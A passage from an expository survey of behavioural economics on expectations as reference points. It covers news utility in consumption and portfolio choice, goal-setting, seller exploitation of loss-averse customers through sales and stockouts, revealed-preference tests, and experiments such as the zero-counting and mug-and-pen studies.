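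Early in life, the consumer faces many years of uncertain income and saves as a precaution. As the uncertainty diminishes, her tendency to overspend outweighs her caution, and she has to reduce her spending later. At retirement her income becomes certain. Overspending would then mean a sure future loss, so she stops, and her spending falls. Pagel concludes that the delayed response makes the consumer better off, while the rise and fall in spending over her life and the drop at retirement make her worse off.

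Pagel also estimates the preference parameters from American household data and finds values in line with those from experiments. But economists already knew about the three patterns and have other explanations for each, including habits, present bias and limits on borrowing. Pagel argues that news utility explains all three without special assumptions about how income develops. One of the patterns is disputed, since a study she cites found no drop at retirement after accounting for poor health and the work people do at home. Her newer predictions, such as a more delayed response to income when people have longer to live, would be a stricter test.

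### Leaving the portfolio unopened

In standard finance theory, investors should trade frequently to keep the proportion of shares they want, but many hardly look at their portfolios. Pagel (2018), in *A News-Utility Theory for Inattention and Delegation in Portfolio Choice*, explains this inattention as avoidance of news. The investor in the model keeps shares in a brokerage account and pays daily expenses from a checking account, so she can ignore the shares for a while.

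If she looks, she gets good or bad news, and the expected harm is proportional to the standard deviation of the risk. If she does not look, she cannot adjust her spending to her wealth, but a small departure from the best level of spending does very little harm, and that harm grows with the variance. Halving the time since she last looked halves the variance. The harm from not looking then also halves, while the expected harm from looking falls by less than a third. Over short enough intervals, she therefore prefers not to look.

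Ignoring the portfolio makes it riskier, so the investor will pay a manager to adjust it for her. Pagel reports that with plausible parameters the model matches findings that a typical investor rebalances about once a year and gives up 0.5 to 1 percent of the market's return annually for portfolio management. When the investor looks at her portfolio, she tends to sell shares after a rise so that she can enjoy the good news at once. After a fall she tends to hold them, which keeps the bad news uncertain until her expectations have adjusted.

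She would also like to commit to looking at her shares less often than she does. While she ignores them, she knows exactly how much is in her checking account, so extra spending means a sure loss later and she keeps to her plan. Each time she opens the brokerage account, the uncertainty tempts her to overspend.

Pagel's simulations also allow the investor to receive informative signals about her shares, and bad signals make her less willing to check her account. This is compatible with Kőszegi and Rabin's example of the person who seeks more news after a bad letter, because their result applies only when further news is too weak to reverse the first, whereas opening the account reveals everything.

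How much an agent should avoid news depends on how often her reference point adjusts. Pagel acknowledges in *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependent Preferences and Asset Pricing* that the economist is free to choose the length of a period, and chooses a biannual one because it fits the historical returns on shares and their volatility. The portfolio model reduces this problem by letting the investor decide how often to look at the portfolio, but it gives no independent evidence of how fast expectations adjust.

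### Setting a high goal for a later self

Apart from the pleasure of anticipation, the motives discussed so far give the agent reasons to keep her expectations low and steady. She may also want to raise them to make herself work. A student who plans in September to study hard knows that the work will seem more unpleasant in December. If she can make herself expect a good mark when December comes, slacking will risk a loss, and she may study more to avoid it.

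Economists describe this as a conflict between a planner, who sets the goal, and a doer, who chooses the effort. They may be the same person at different times, or two people, such as a teacher and a student. In *Expectations or rational expectations* (Young, 2024), the doer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also her probability of success. Success is worth v. Effort costs C(e) in the planner's view, but to the doer it seems to cost C(e)/β, where β is at most 1. A lower β means a larger conflict. With β = 0.5, the work seems twice as costly to the doer as to the planner.

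The planner sets a goal g, which is also a level of effort. The doer's reference point is the probability of success that this effort would give her. Young leaves out the pleasure of gains and weights losses by a parameter called k here, to keep it apart from λ. If the doer fails, her loss is kvg, since the disappointment is proportional to the chance of success she had counted on. She therefore maximises

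ev − C(e)/β − (1 − e)kvg,

which gives the condition

C′(e) = βv(1 + kg),

where C′(e) is the cost of a little more effort in the planner's view. A higher goal makes her work harder. The planner wants C′(e) = v, and can achieve this by setting

g = (1 − β)/(βk),

provided that this is no more than 1. If it is more than 1, the planner sets the highest possible goal and still gets less effort than she wants.

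For a numerical illustration, let v = 1, k = 1 and C′(e) = e/(1 − e). The planner then wants an effort of 50 percent:

| β | Effort without a goal | Best goal | Effort with the best goal | Effort if the goal must be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44% | 25% | 50% | 55% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 67% | 50% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 100% | 33% | 24% |

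When the conflict is small, the best goal has to be low because a higher one would make the doer work too hard, so she exceeds the best goal. When the conflict is large, she falls short of it. Her effort equals the goal at only one value of β.

The last column applies the requirement of earlier models to the same numbers. As Young describes them, models by Hsiaw and by Koch and Nafziger treat self-set goals as rational expectations, so the planner can choose only a goal that the doer will meet exactly. Hsiaw's work includes a partial exception, in which a person who has some chance of renegotiating her goal later lowers it as far as possible and then exceeds it. This does not explain why people fall short. In some of Koch and Nafziger's models, people set goals for uncertain results instead of effort, so a person can miss her goal through bad luck.

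The requirement of accuracy does not make the planner worse off when effort determines the result exactly. The doer can then avoid any loss by meeting the goal, and each unit by which she falls short adds a loss with the full weight k. A goal of 50 percent leads to an effort of 50 percent as long as β is at least 0.5. When luck also matters, even a doer who meets the goal may fail and feel a loss. A little more effort reduces her expected loss only in proportion to the success she expected, with a weight of kg instead of k, so the planner may need a higher goal to get the same effort.

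These calculations assume that the planner does not mind the doer's disappointment, which may be true of some managers but is odd for a person setting goals for herself. Young also considers a planner who feels losses with the same weight k, measured against the effort she correctly predicts. If k is below 1, the pattern is much the same. If k is 1 or more, the planner would rather not try for success, so she sets no goal. An agent with CPE preferences starts refusing some free chances of a prize at a similar threshold, for the same reason.

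A further difficulty is explaining how a self-set goal could motivate someone who knows she will miss it. If a student sets a goal of 67 percent but knows she will score only 50 percent, her reference point in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory is 50 percent, so the goal should not motivate her. Young's model avoids this by letting the goal set the doer's reference point directly. This is plausible if a teacher sets the goal and the student takes it seriously. If the student sets it herself, either her later self must forget what her earlier self knew, or people must be able to feel a loss when they miss a target they never expected to reach.

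People often miss their goals. Young cites a survey in which only 25 percent of marathon runners achieved their target time, and a field experiment in which 47 percent of college students completed fewer practice exams than the goal they had set themselves. In another study, people missed their goals less often on simple tasks, where effort is more likely to bring success, as Young's model predicts. But none of the studies that Young uses to test the model was designed to explain why people miss goals, and overconfidence would also produce many of these failures. An overconfident runner expects to reach her target, whereas Young's planner expects the doer to miss it. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask people separately what they are aiming for and what they expect to achieve.

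## Exploiting an agent by shaping what it expects

A teacher who sets a student a high goal changes the student's expectations to make her work harder. A trader can change a customer's expectations for profit. The customer will pay more for a pair of shoes if she expected to own them, and she will sell them for less if she expected to have the money. A trader who controls her expectations may therefore be able to sell her the shoes at a high price and buy them back at a low one.

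### A cycle of two trades

The shoes are worth 1 to the shopper from the earlier examples, who has η = 1 and λ = 3. A trader promises her the shoes for 0.4, and she becomes certain that she will buy them at that price. On the day of the sale, the trader asks for 1.1.

If she buys at a price p, her consumption utility is 1 − p and she feels a loss of 3(p − 0.4) on the extra money, so her total utility is 2.2 − 4p. If she refuses, she feels a loss of 3 from missing the shoes and a gain of 0.4 from the money she keeps, so her total utility is −2.6. She will therefore pay up to 1.2. At 1.1, she buys because her utility is −2.2, compared with −2.6 if she refuses.

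The trader now leads her to expect to sell the shoes back for 0.6. If she sells, her utility is 0.6. If she keeps them, she has shoes worth 1 and an unexpected gain of 1, but missing out on the money is a loss of 1.8, so her utility is 0.2. She therefore sells. At any price s, selling as expected gives her a utility of s and keeping the shoes gives her 2 − 3s, so she will sell for as little as 0.5.

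She has paid 1.1 and received 0.6, so she is 0.5 poorer and, as at the start, has no shoes. Economists and philosophers call a series of trades a money pump when the agent accepts each trade but is certain to end up worse off.

### Attachment and comparison

Kőszegi and Rabin identify two ways a buyer's expectations affect what she will pay for a pair of shoes. If she thought she was likely to get them, going without them hurts more, so she will pay more (the attachment effect). If she expected to pay little, a high price feels like a bigger loss, so she will pay less (the comparison effect).

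Suppose she expected a low price L with probability q, and otherwise a price so high that she would not have bought. If the price unexpectedly turns out to lie in between, the most she will pay, with η = 1 and λ = 3, is

½(1 + q + qL).

| Chance of the low price (q) | Low price of 0 | Low price of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.20 |

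Reading down a column gives the attachment effect, and reading across a row gives the comparison effect. The comparison effect violates the law of demand in a limited sense, because if the shop lowers a price at which she expected to buy, she becomes less willing to pay a higher price. With her expectations held fixed, she is still less willing to buy at a higher price.

Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who "throw a lowball": they promise a very low price, then try to raise it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. The comparison effect limits this trick. A seller who wants 1.3 for the shoes will fail if he promised them for 0.4 but succeed if he promised them for 0.8, because the customer will then pay up to 1.4.

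### Why the cycle is hard to repeat

The first trade depends on the trader breaking a promise. A shopper with rational expectations can believe him once, if most traders keep their word. But if he breaks his promise every week, she will come to expect a price of 1.1. That is more than the shoes are worth to her, so her preferred personal equilibrium (PPE) is not to buy.

The trader can make the second trade without lying, but only if she adopts a poor plan. Selling at 0.6 is a personal equilibrium (PE), as the calculation above shows. Keeping the shoes is also a PE, since someone who expects to keep them gets 1 if she does and −1.8 if she sells. Keeping is worth more in advance, so selling is not her preferred personal equilibrium (PPE). The trader therefore has to steer her to the worse plan or break a second promise. For example, if he had promised to buy the shoes back for 1.1, she would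 expect to sell, and she would still accept 0.6 when he cut the price at the last moment.

Someone who does not reliably find her PPE is easier to exploit. Buying at 1.1 is also a PE, because the price is between 0.5 and 2, so the trader could openly lead her to expect that price instead of surprising her with it. The exploit still works only if she fails to look ahead. If she foresaw both trades, she would expect to end up with no shoes and 0.5 less money. Going through with them would give her −0.5, while refusing the first trade would leave her with an unexpected gain of 0.5. She would therefore refuse, so the full cycle is never a PE for an agent who sees it as a single plan.

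### Sales that deceive nobody

A trader who sometimes honours the low price can exploit a shopper without surprising her. For example, a shop could announce that the shoes will cost 0.4 with 20 percent probability and 1.2 otherwise, and keep its word. The shopper knows these probabilities and how she will react to each price.

| Plan | Utility in advance | PE? |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | No |
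| Buy only at 0.4 | −0.33 | Yes |
| Buy at both prices | −0.30 | Yes |

As in the earlier example with prices of 0.2 and 1.1, she cannot plan never to buy, and her PPE is to buy at both prices, which removes the risk of going home without the shoes. She pays 1.04 on average for shoes worth 1 to her. With a single fixed price, the shop could not have charged her more than 1.

In *Regular prices and sales*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014) prove that a monopolist can profit in this way from any degree of loss aversion. In their model, the seller commits to a probability distribution of prices, the customer learns it and makes her plan, and then the seller draws a price. The seller's best distribution combines many low sale prices with one high regular price. With η = 1, λ = 3 and a product worth 1, they put the sale prices between 0.5 and about 0.81, and the regular price at about 1.47. Their formula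 for the sale prices implies that sales occur about 38 percent of the time, so the customer pays about 1.16 on average. She would be better off if she could expect never to buy and follow through.

The sale prices work as a chain. At a price of 0.5, she buys even if she never expected to. A small chance of that price gives her some expectation of having the product, so she will also buy at a slightly higher price, and expecting to do so makes her more attached to the product. Each sale price therefore needs only a small probability. By contrast, she would refuse the regular price if she had planned to buy only in the sales. She plans to pay it because, in advance, she dislikes the risk of going without the product.

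If she needs a new product every month, then over a long enough period she will almost certainly pay more in total than the products are worth to her, even though she foresaw everything. This is not strictly a money pump, since she may get a bargain on any one visit. Like the woman who could not plan on a light meal, she takes her earlier expectations as given when she decides, even though her readiness to buy raised them.

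This strategy depends on three assumptions. The seller must be able to commit to the sales, because once customers have formed their expectations he would rather charge everyone the regular price. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that a concern for reputation could hold him to it. The seller must also know what the product is worth to the customer. Someone who values it far more than the highest price still gains from buying. And the customer must feel gains and losses on the product and the money separately. If she judged the purchase by its value minus its price, she would pay exactly 1 whatever she had expected, and random prices would gain the seller nothing.

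Competition also protects her. If two shops with the same costs announce their price distributions and she chooses between them before forming her expectations, each charges a fixed price equal to its cost, because she would avoid a shop that planned to manipulate her. She is also protected if checking the price takes more than 0.5 in effort, because she can then credibly plan never to look.

Supermarket prices resemble the predicted pattern. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite studies in which regular prices change about once a year, while temporary changes, mostly cuts, average 22 percent of the regular price. Many other retailers, such as cinemas, seldom hold irregular sales. A more common explanation of sales is that shops use them to sell to customers who will not pay the regular price. In models based on this explanation, a seller holds a sale only if it raises that day's profits, whereas in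 Heidhues and Kőszegi's model the seller earns more on days without a sale. Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no systematic evidence on this difference, and no compelling evidence that their mechanism matters more than others.

### Bargains in short supply

A shop can create the same uncertainty with fixed prices by running out of stock. *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers* (Rosato, 2016) models a shop that offers a bargain on one product and a poor deal on a substitute, as many American shops do on Black Friday.

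His numerical example, put into dollars and with the usual η and λ, could describe a shop that sells two models of television. The better one is worth $900 to each customer and costs the shop $540. The worse one is worth $600 and costs $300. If the shop had to keep both models in stock, it would sell the better one for $900 and make $360 per customer. Instead, it sells the better one for $450 to a random quarter of its customers and offers the rest the worse one for $900.

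A customer cannot plan to stay away, because at $450 she would buy the better set even if she had not expected to. She therefore expects a 25 percent chance of getting a television. Given that expectation, planning to buy the inferior set if the bargain has gone looks no worse to her in advance than planning to go without, and Rosato assumes that she buys when she is indifferent. On average she pays $112.50 more than the sets are worth to her. The shop loses $90 on every bargain but makes $427.50 per customer overall.

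The shop may discount the better product because the customer will pay more to avoid the disappointment of missing it. Rosato finds that the shop may do this even when the better product also has the larger surplus over its cost.

The shop tells customers the truth about its prices and its stock. American rules against bait advertising require a shop to have enough stock to meet reasonable demand unless its advertisement discloses that supplies are limited. In Rosato's model this disclosure does not protect customers, because they become attached to the purchase by knowing that they have some chance of getting the bargain. Field studies he cites fit this account. In one, customers were more willing to accept a substitute if the missing product had been on sale or the shop had announced limited supplies. In another, customers who were surprised by the shortage were more likely to leave with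 nothing. But a customer who needs a television and has already travelled to the shop may buy the substitute for those reasons alone.

Auctioneers can also use attachment. In an auction with a public reserve price, a bidder who values the item below the reserve knows that she cannot win, so she doesn't become attached to it. Balzer and Rosato (2023) show in *Never Say Never* that a secret, random reserve price brings in more money than a public one. If the reserve is usually high but has a tiny chance of being low, every bidder has some hope of winning and bids more to avoid losing the item. They assume that bidders are loss averse about the item but not about money.

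### Unlimited profits from gambles

The sellers described so far can charge only a limited price. With η = 1 and λ = 3, no expectation can make the shopper pay more than 2 for shoes worth 1. By contrast, Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) conclude in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* that a firm can make an arbitrarily large expected profit by selling a gamble to a single customer, under conditions that nearly all the usual versions of prospect theory satisfy.

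One way to exploit an agent is to sell her a tiny chance of a huge prize, because people in prospect theory give too much weight to small probabilities. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a person treats a chance of one in a million roughly as if it were one in 4,600. She would pay $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning $37 million, which is worth $37 on average. Multiplying the price and the prize by the same amount doesn't change her choice in this formula, so she would also pay $1 million for the same chance of $37 billion. Liu, Miller and Psomas likewise find in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* that a seller can earn any amount from such a buyer with extreme lotteries. A real customer has limited wealth and would doubt that the seller could pay, so the result is better evidence of a flaw in these formulas than of what sellers can earn.

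Azevedo and Gottlieb's paper does not directly bear on expectation-based reference points. Its customers have ordinary prospect theory preferences, and the firm does not profit by changing what they expect. Heidhues and Kőszegi, Rosato, and Balzer and Rosato all use Kőszegi and Rabin's model, in which people weight probabilities correctly.

### What counts as a coherent choice

Economists usually call choices coherent if they could come from a single ranking of all the options. Blow and Crawford point out that reference-dependent choices can still be coherent, because a person can have a complete and transitive ranking of changes from her reference point. But if her options determine her expectations, her ranking can change when the options do.

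In *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) examined what an observer could learn from choices among sure outcomes if people followed PE. They found that the choices PE allows are the same as those generated by a complete binary relation, which compares every pair of options but need not be transitive. The test for a PE compares options two at a time and doesn't require the comparisons to be consistent with one another.

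When the shopper chooses between the shoes and 0.7 in money, either choice can be a PE, and the same is true if the money is 0.6. She can therefore look indifferent in both cases, even though she always prefers 0.7 to 0.6. A trader could exploit this by selling her the shoes for 0.7 and buying them back for 0.6, if he could choose her plan each time and she did not look ahead.

PPE is more restrictive, but it also permits choices that no single ranking can explain. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, illustrates this with a man called Larry, who has η = 1 and λ = 3 and can choose among three prospects:

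- A: $1,000 for certain
- B: an equal chance of nothing or $2,900
- C: a 50 percent chance of nothing, a 25 percent chance of $2,000 and a 25 percent chance of $4,100

| Menu | Larry's choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | B |

If Larry fully expects each prospect and gets it, A is worth 1,000 to him, B is worth 0 and C is worth −262.5. He would always like to plan on A. But if C is available and he expects A, switching to C is worth 1,050, which is more than A's 1,000, so he cannot keep to his plan. Adding C to a menu of A and B therefore changes his choice from A to B, even though he does not choose C.

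These choices form a cycle, and a trader might try to turn it into a money pump. Suppose Larry holds A. The trader offers to exchange it for C, then C for B, and then B for A, charging $10 each time. If Larry thinks each offer is the last and has had time to get used to the offer, he accepts all three and ends up with $970 instead of $1,000. But he has then been wrong twice about what he would end up with, and rational expectations rule out such mistakes if the trader does this regularly. If he foresaw all three exchanges, he would see that he'd be $30 better off refusing them, and the plan to accept them would not be a PE.

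An inconsistency across menus is between choices someone would make in separate situations. She loses money for certain only if she faces those situations one after another and fails to see how they connect. Larry's choices violate the standard definition of coherence, but a trader cannot exploit them repeatedly if Larry foresees the offers. The customers of Heidhues and Kőszegi's monopolist foresee everything but still lose on average, because they cannot commit themselves to staying away.

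Gul and Pesendorfer's result raised the worry that the theory could fit almost any behaviour, since nobody observes the reference point directly. Freeman answers this worry for PPE by giving conditions on a person's choices among lotteries that hold exactly when some general version of the model fits those choices. One condition, called Expansion, is that an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from the two menus combined. This rules out a familiar pattern in which a shopper chooses one camera over each of two others separately but chooses one of the others when she sees all three.

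Another condition limits how a larger menu can change a choice. Suppose someone chooses A when only A and B are available, and also chooses A from a larger menu that includes B. Then she must not choose B alone from any part of the larger menu that contains both. An additional option can give her a reason not to plan on A, as C does for Larry, but if nothing in the larger menu gives her such a reason, nothing in a smaller part of it can. An observer can check these conditions without knowing what anyone expected. They do not test Kőszegi and Rabin's particular formula for gains and losses, and Freeman leaves that test for later work.

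### Mistaking disappointment for low quality

The agents considered so far know why an outcome pleases or disappoints them. In *Learning with misattribution of reference dependence*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) describe an agent who attributes to the outcome itself a feeling that came from her expectations. For example, a diner who expected a superb meal and gets a good one feels let down, and may conclude that the restaurant is poor.

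In their model, the agent expects a quality θ (theta) and experiences a quality x. The reference point is a single number, the average she expects. She feels gains and losses with weight η but thinks that their weight is only η̂, a smaller number. When she works backwards from her feelings to the quality, her estimate is

x̂ = θ + (x − θ)(1 + η)/(1 + η̂)

if x is above θ. If x is below θ, the fraction becomes (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η̂λ). Both fractions are greater than 1, so she exaggerates every surprise, and if she is loss averse she exaggerates bad ones more. In the extreme case where η̂ is 0, and with η = 1 and λ = 3, she doubles pleasant surprises and quadruples unpleasant ones.

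She then updates her expectation as if x̂ were the true quality. The result depends on how much weight she gives to the new experience, which is large if her earlier expectation was only a vague guess. Suppose the true quality is 50:

| Quality she expected | Quality she thinks she experienced | New expectation, 60% weight on the experience | New expectation, 10% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 52 | 42 |
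| 60 | 20 | 36 | 56 |

An unbiased agent who gave the experience a weight of 60 percent would end up at 46 after expecting 40 and at 54 after expecting 60, so a restaurant would benefit from raising her hopes. With the biased agent, the restaurant does better to restrain them, but only while her expectation is imprecise. If she gives the experience a weight of 10 percent, the restaurant again does better to raise her hopes.

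Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong show other ways to make an agent think well of a product, an employer or a policy. One is to arrange a fixed set of experiences from worst to best, because each looks better after a worse one and the agent gives recent experiences too much weight. Another is to make early experiences a little worse to make later ones better. A trader making a single sale wants the customer to count on having the product, but a firm that depends on her later opinion of it may want her to expect little.

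The error does not disappear with experience. If the quality is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the agent with the numbers above settles on an expectation of about 33, where the exaggerated good and bad surprises balance, although the true average is 50. She is more pessimistic when outcomes vary more, so she may abandon something worthwhile because it is unpredictable.

Some evidence suggests that people make this kind of mistake. After an organisation in India improved workers' housing, workers who had heard about the improvements in advance rated their living conditions lower than workers who had not. In an experiment by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, participants did either a neutral task or the same task with an unpleasant noise. Some learned which task they would do from a coin toss just before starting, while others were almost certain beforehand. Hours later, the coin-toss group was more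 willing to continue the neutral task for pay and less willing to continue the noisy one. Other studies have found the opposite error, in which people interpret an experience as closer to what they expected than it was. Raising these people's expectations would improve their opinion, so a firm would have to know which error its customers make before deciding whether to hold down their expectations.

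## Experiments and field studies on expectations as reference points

Expectations can act as reference points even if nobody manages them. For example, a worker may resent a small raise because she expected a larger one. Most experiments in this field test whether expectations affect people's choices. Fewer test whether people lower their expectations to feel better later, which is harder to show.

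### Counting zeros for an uncertain payment

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, paid students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, a task they chose because it was boring and pointless. Each student worked alone for as long as she liked, up to an hour. Before starting, she picked one of two sealed envelopes, which she opened only after she stopped working. One contained a card entitling her to whatever she had earned, at 20 cents a table, and the other a card entitling her to a fixed sum. The fixed sum was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

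In the standard theory of effort, the fixed sum makes no difference. One more table adds 20 cents with a probability of 50 percent, whatever the other card says. The fixed sum also makes no difference if the status quo is the reference point, since both groups arrived with the same amount of money. But if expectations are the reference point, a student will want her earnings to be close to the fixed sum, so that neither card can disappoint her much. Abeler and colleagues use choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE), in which her choice becomes her reference point before she learns the result. On average, one more table is then worth

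- 10 + 5η(λ − 1) cents while her earnings are below the fixed sum
- 10 − 5η(λ − 1) cents once they are above it.

With η = 1 and λ = 2, for example, these are 15 and 5 cents. A higher fixed sum should therefore make students work longer, and many of them should stop exactly when they reach it. Both predictions held:

| | Fixed sum of €3 | Fixed sum of €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings on stopping | €7.37 | €9.22 |
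| Stopped at exactly €3 | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly €7 | 3.3% | 16.7% |

Average earnings differ by €1.85, or 25 percent, but the standard error is 92 cents, so the true difference could easily be much smaller or larger. The clustering at €3 and €7 is the more distinctive result, because few other theories predict it.

Abeler and colleagues used two further groups of 60 to test whether students stopped at €3 only because they kept seeing that number. In one group, the cards offered €5 plus earnings or a flat €8, so the number 3 never appeared, but stopping at €3 guaranteed the same payment from either card. About 13 percent stopped there. In the other group, students kept their earnings for certain and had an even chance of an extra €3. They saw the number just as often, but stopping at €3 no longer protected them from disappointment, and only about 3 percent did so. Students who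 were more loss averse in a separate set of lottery choices also stopped closer to the fixed sum.

A student who stops at exactly the fixed sum is managing her expectations honestly, because she gives up the chance of earning more and in return knows what she will get. Most students in the €3 group, however, kept working beyond that point. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the values used for most of the earlier examples, counting another table after reaching the fixed sum is worth nothing to a student, so nobody who dislikes counting should continue. In this version of the theory, η(λ − 1) must have been below 2 for those who continued.

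### Later studies of effort

Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with a much larger sample. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, calls the result a weak replication.

Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, extended the design to three possible payments. A student received a high fixed sum with probability p, a low fixed sum with probability q, and otherwise her earnings. Under CPE, while her earnings are between the two fixed sums, a table that pays w is worth

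(1 − p − q) · w · [1 + η(λ − 1)(p − q)].

If some of the probability moves from the low sum to the high one, this value rises, so effort should rise too, or at least not fall. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues instead found that effort rose and fell substantially as expectations changed. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory than a small positive effect, which could mean that people are only slightly loss averse.

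Field studies of work are more favourable, but they do not isolate expectations as well. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng used New York taxi drivers' average earnings on each day of the week as a stand-in for what they expected to earn, and found that drivers behaved as if they had targets for income and hours near those levels. The study did not randomly assign expectations, so the finding depends on the statistical model. Fehr, Goette and Lienhard (2013), in *Loss Aversion and Effort*, randomly delayed some workers on the way to a possible earnings target, and those workers then put in more effort. The delay had no such effect on workers with a fixed wage. This is good evidence that people work harder when they are behind a target, but the target could be a habit or a round number rather than what they expected to earn.

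### Mugs, pens and the chance to trade

In the usual endowment-effect experiment, a participant receives a mug and is then unexpectedly offered the chance to exchange it for a pen. If she is reluctant to trade because she expected to keep the mug, she should be less reluctant when she knows from the start that she will probably be able to trade.

Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, tested whether expectations act as reference points. In one experiment, 45 participants received a mug, and a coin toss determined whether each had a 10 or a 90 percent chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Of those with a 10 percent chance, 77 percent chose to keep the mug, compared with 44 percent of those with a 90 percent chance. In a second experiment, people put a value on an item. Ericson and Fuster concluded from both experiments that expectations at least partly determine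 the reference point.

The result reversed when participants could not see that chance had determined their probability of being able to trade. Among the 63 participants in that version, 38 percent of those unlikely to be able to trade chose the mug, compared with 71 percent of the others. Participants may have taken the probability as a hint about the mug's value. Either this hint was stronger than the effect of expectations, or that effect was weak to begin with.

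Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, removed ownership altogether. The 102 participants each sat in front of a mug and a pen and tossed a coin to determine which one they were assigned. Some had a 99 percent chance of having to take the assigned item and a 1 percent chance of taking the one they chose. For others these probabilities were reversed. Everyone then took a two-question quiz on the probabilities, and 94 answered both questions correctly on the first attempt.

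The more extreme probabilities made this a sharper test. According to the formula that Heffetz gives for the preferred personal equilibrium (PPE), a participant with η = 1 and λ = 3 who has a mug as her default should behave as follows:

| Chance that her own choice counts | She chooses the mug if it is worth at least |
|---|---|
| 1% or 10% | 0.50 pens |
| 90% | 0.67 pens |
| 99% | 0.96 pens |

Given these numbers, Ericson and Fuster should have found only a modest difference between their groups, and Heffetz and List should have found a large one.

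Heffetz and List found no sign of the predicted effect. Overall, 80 percent of those whose coin assigned them the mug chose it, compared with 67 percent of those assigned the pen. But the gap was 8 percentage points among people who were almost certain to get the assigned item and 17 points among people almost certain to get their choice, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In a second experiment with 434 participants, neither the coin nor the probabilities had a clear effect.

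The published version, *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), concludes that merely assigning someone an item can affect her choice, but that expectations do not play a large role. According to the blog post *Heffetz and List 2014 on Reference* (2015), two of the paper's three experiments resembled those of Ericson and Fuster and did not reproduce their result.

A larger set of experiments, with 930 participants, varied the probability that people would be forced to exchange an item. Someone who will probably lose the item does not expect to keep it, so she should be more willing to trade it. *Randomizing Endowments* reports tentative support for this prediction, but small changes in the design altered the results.

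Some experiments produce results that fit the theory without testing the role of expectations. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, asked students to choose among three lotteries. Of the students they handed the riskiest lottery two minutes beforehand, 61 percent chose it, compared with 45 percent of students who started with nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin's model can produce this endowment effect for risk. However, the students knew from the beginning that they could swap, so a student who planned to swap would have expected a different lottery from the one in her hand. The effect may come from holding the ticket rather than from expectations.

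### Beliefs that have not sunk in

Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a person who learns that she will not receive $100 she has long expected. In their example, five minutes is too short for her reference point to adjust, yet participants in a typical laboratory test have only a few minutes to adopt a new one. Heffetz suggests that a belief becomes a reference point once a person has got used to it, however long that takes. Outside the laboratory, people usually get used to a belief as time passes, so the difference between how long they have held it and whether they are used to it seldom matters. In an experiment, a participant may be able to state a probability before she has got used to it.

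Heffetz credits the idea to a 2010 email in which Daniel Kahneman called some experimental instructions clean but "almost ridiculously complicated". Kahneman thought that students might work out the right answers to a quiz, but that no psychologist would agree that the instructions were a good way to change the students' expectations.

Heffetz tested the idea by adding repeated demonstrations to earlier experiments, so that participants could see how often each result occurred. Choices moved in the direction the theory predicts in two experiments based on the mug-and-pen design (480 participants in total), but not in two experiments with the counting task (127 and 120 participants). Heffetz suspects that the counting task is a poor test of the theory, partly because the prediction depends on which equilibrium concept the researcher applies.

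His proposal explains why two experiments with the same probabilities could give different results. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a researcher can always say after a failed test that the beliefs had not sunk in. An independent measure of how well beliefs have sunk in would remove this objection. For example, before they choose, participants could report how surprised they would be by each outcome.

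If Heffetz is right, a person may be able to lower her reference point without believing anything false. A student who knows she has an 80 percent chance of passing could spend a week imagining failure, until it felt more familiar than an outcome with a 20 percent chance normally would. His experiments do not show whether this would work, because the experimenter, not the participant, arranged the demonstrations, and they reflected the true probabilities.

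### People who weigh gains more than losses

Averages can also hide an effect if people differ in their attitudes to gains and losses. Lorenz Goette and colleagues study this problem in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes*, where they describe the results of existing tests of the theory as mixed.

Suppose that η is 1 for everyone, but that λ is 3 for some people and 0.5 for others, so that the second group feels gains more strongly than losses. The table gives the lowest value of the mug at which each person chooses it over the pen:

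| | She expected the mug | She expected the pen |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 3 | 0.50 pens | 2.00 pens |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.33 pens | 0.75 pens |

Expecting to get a mug makes a loss-averse person more likely to choose it over a pen. Someone who enjoys gaining an unexpected pen more than she minds losing the mug becomes less likely to choose the mug. In a sample with both types, these effects can cancel out even though expectations influence everyone. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of participants, which could explain why similar experiments get different results.

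This explanation is easier to test than the idea that beliefs must sink in. A researcher can measure each participant's attitude to gains and losses, then check whether people with opposite attitudes respond to expectations in opposite directions. Abeler and colleagues found an early result of this kind, a link between loss aversion and stopping near the fixed sum.

### Pessimism before a result

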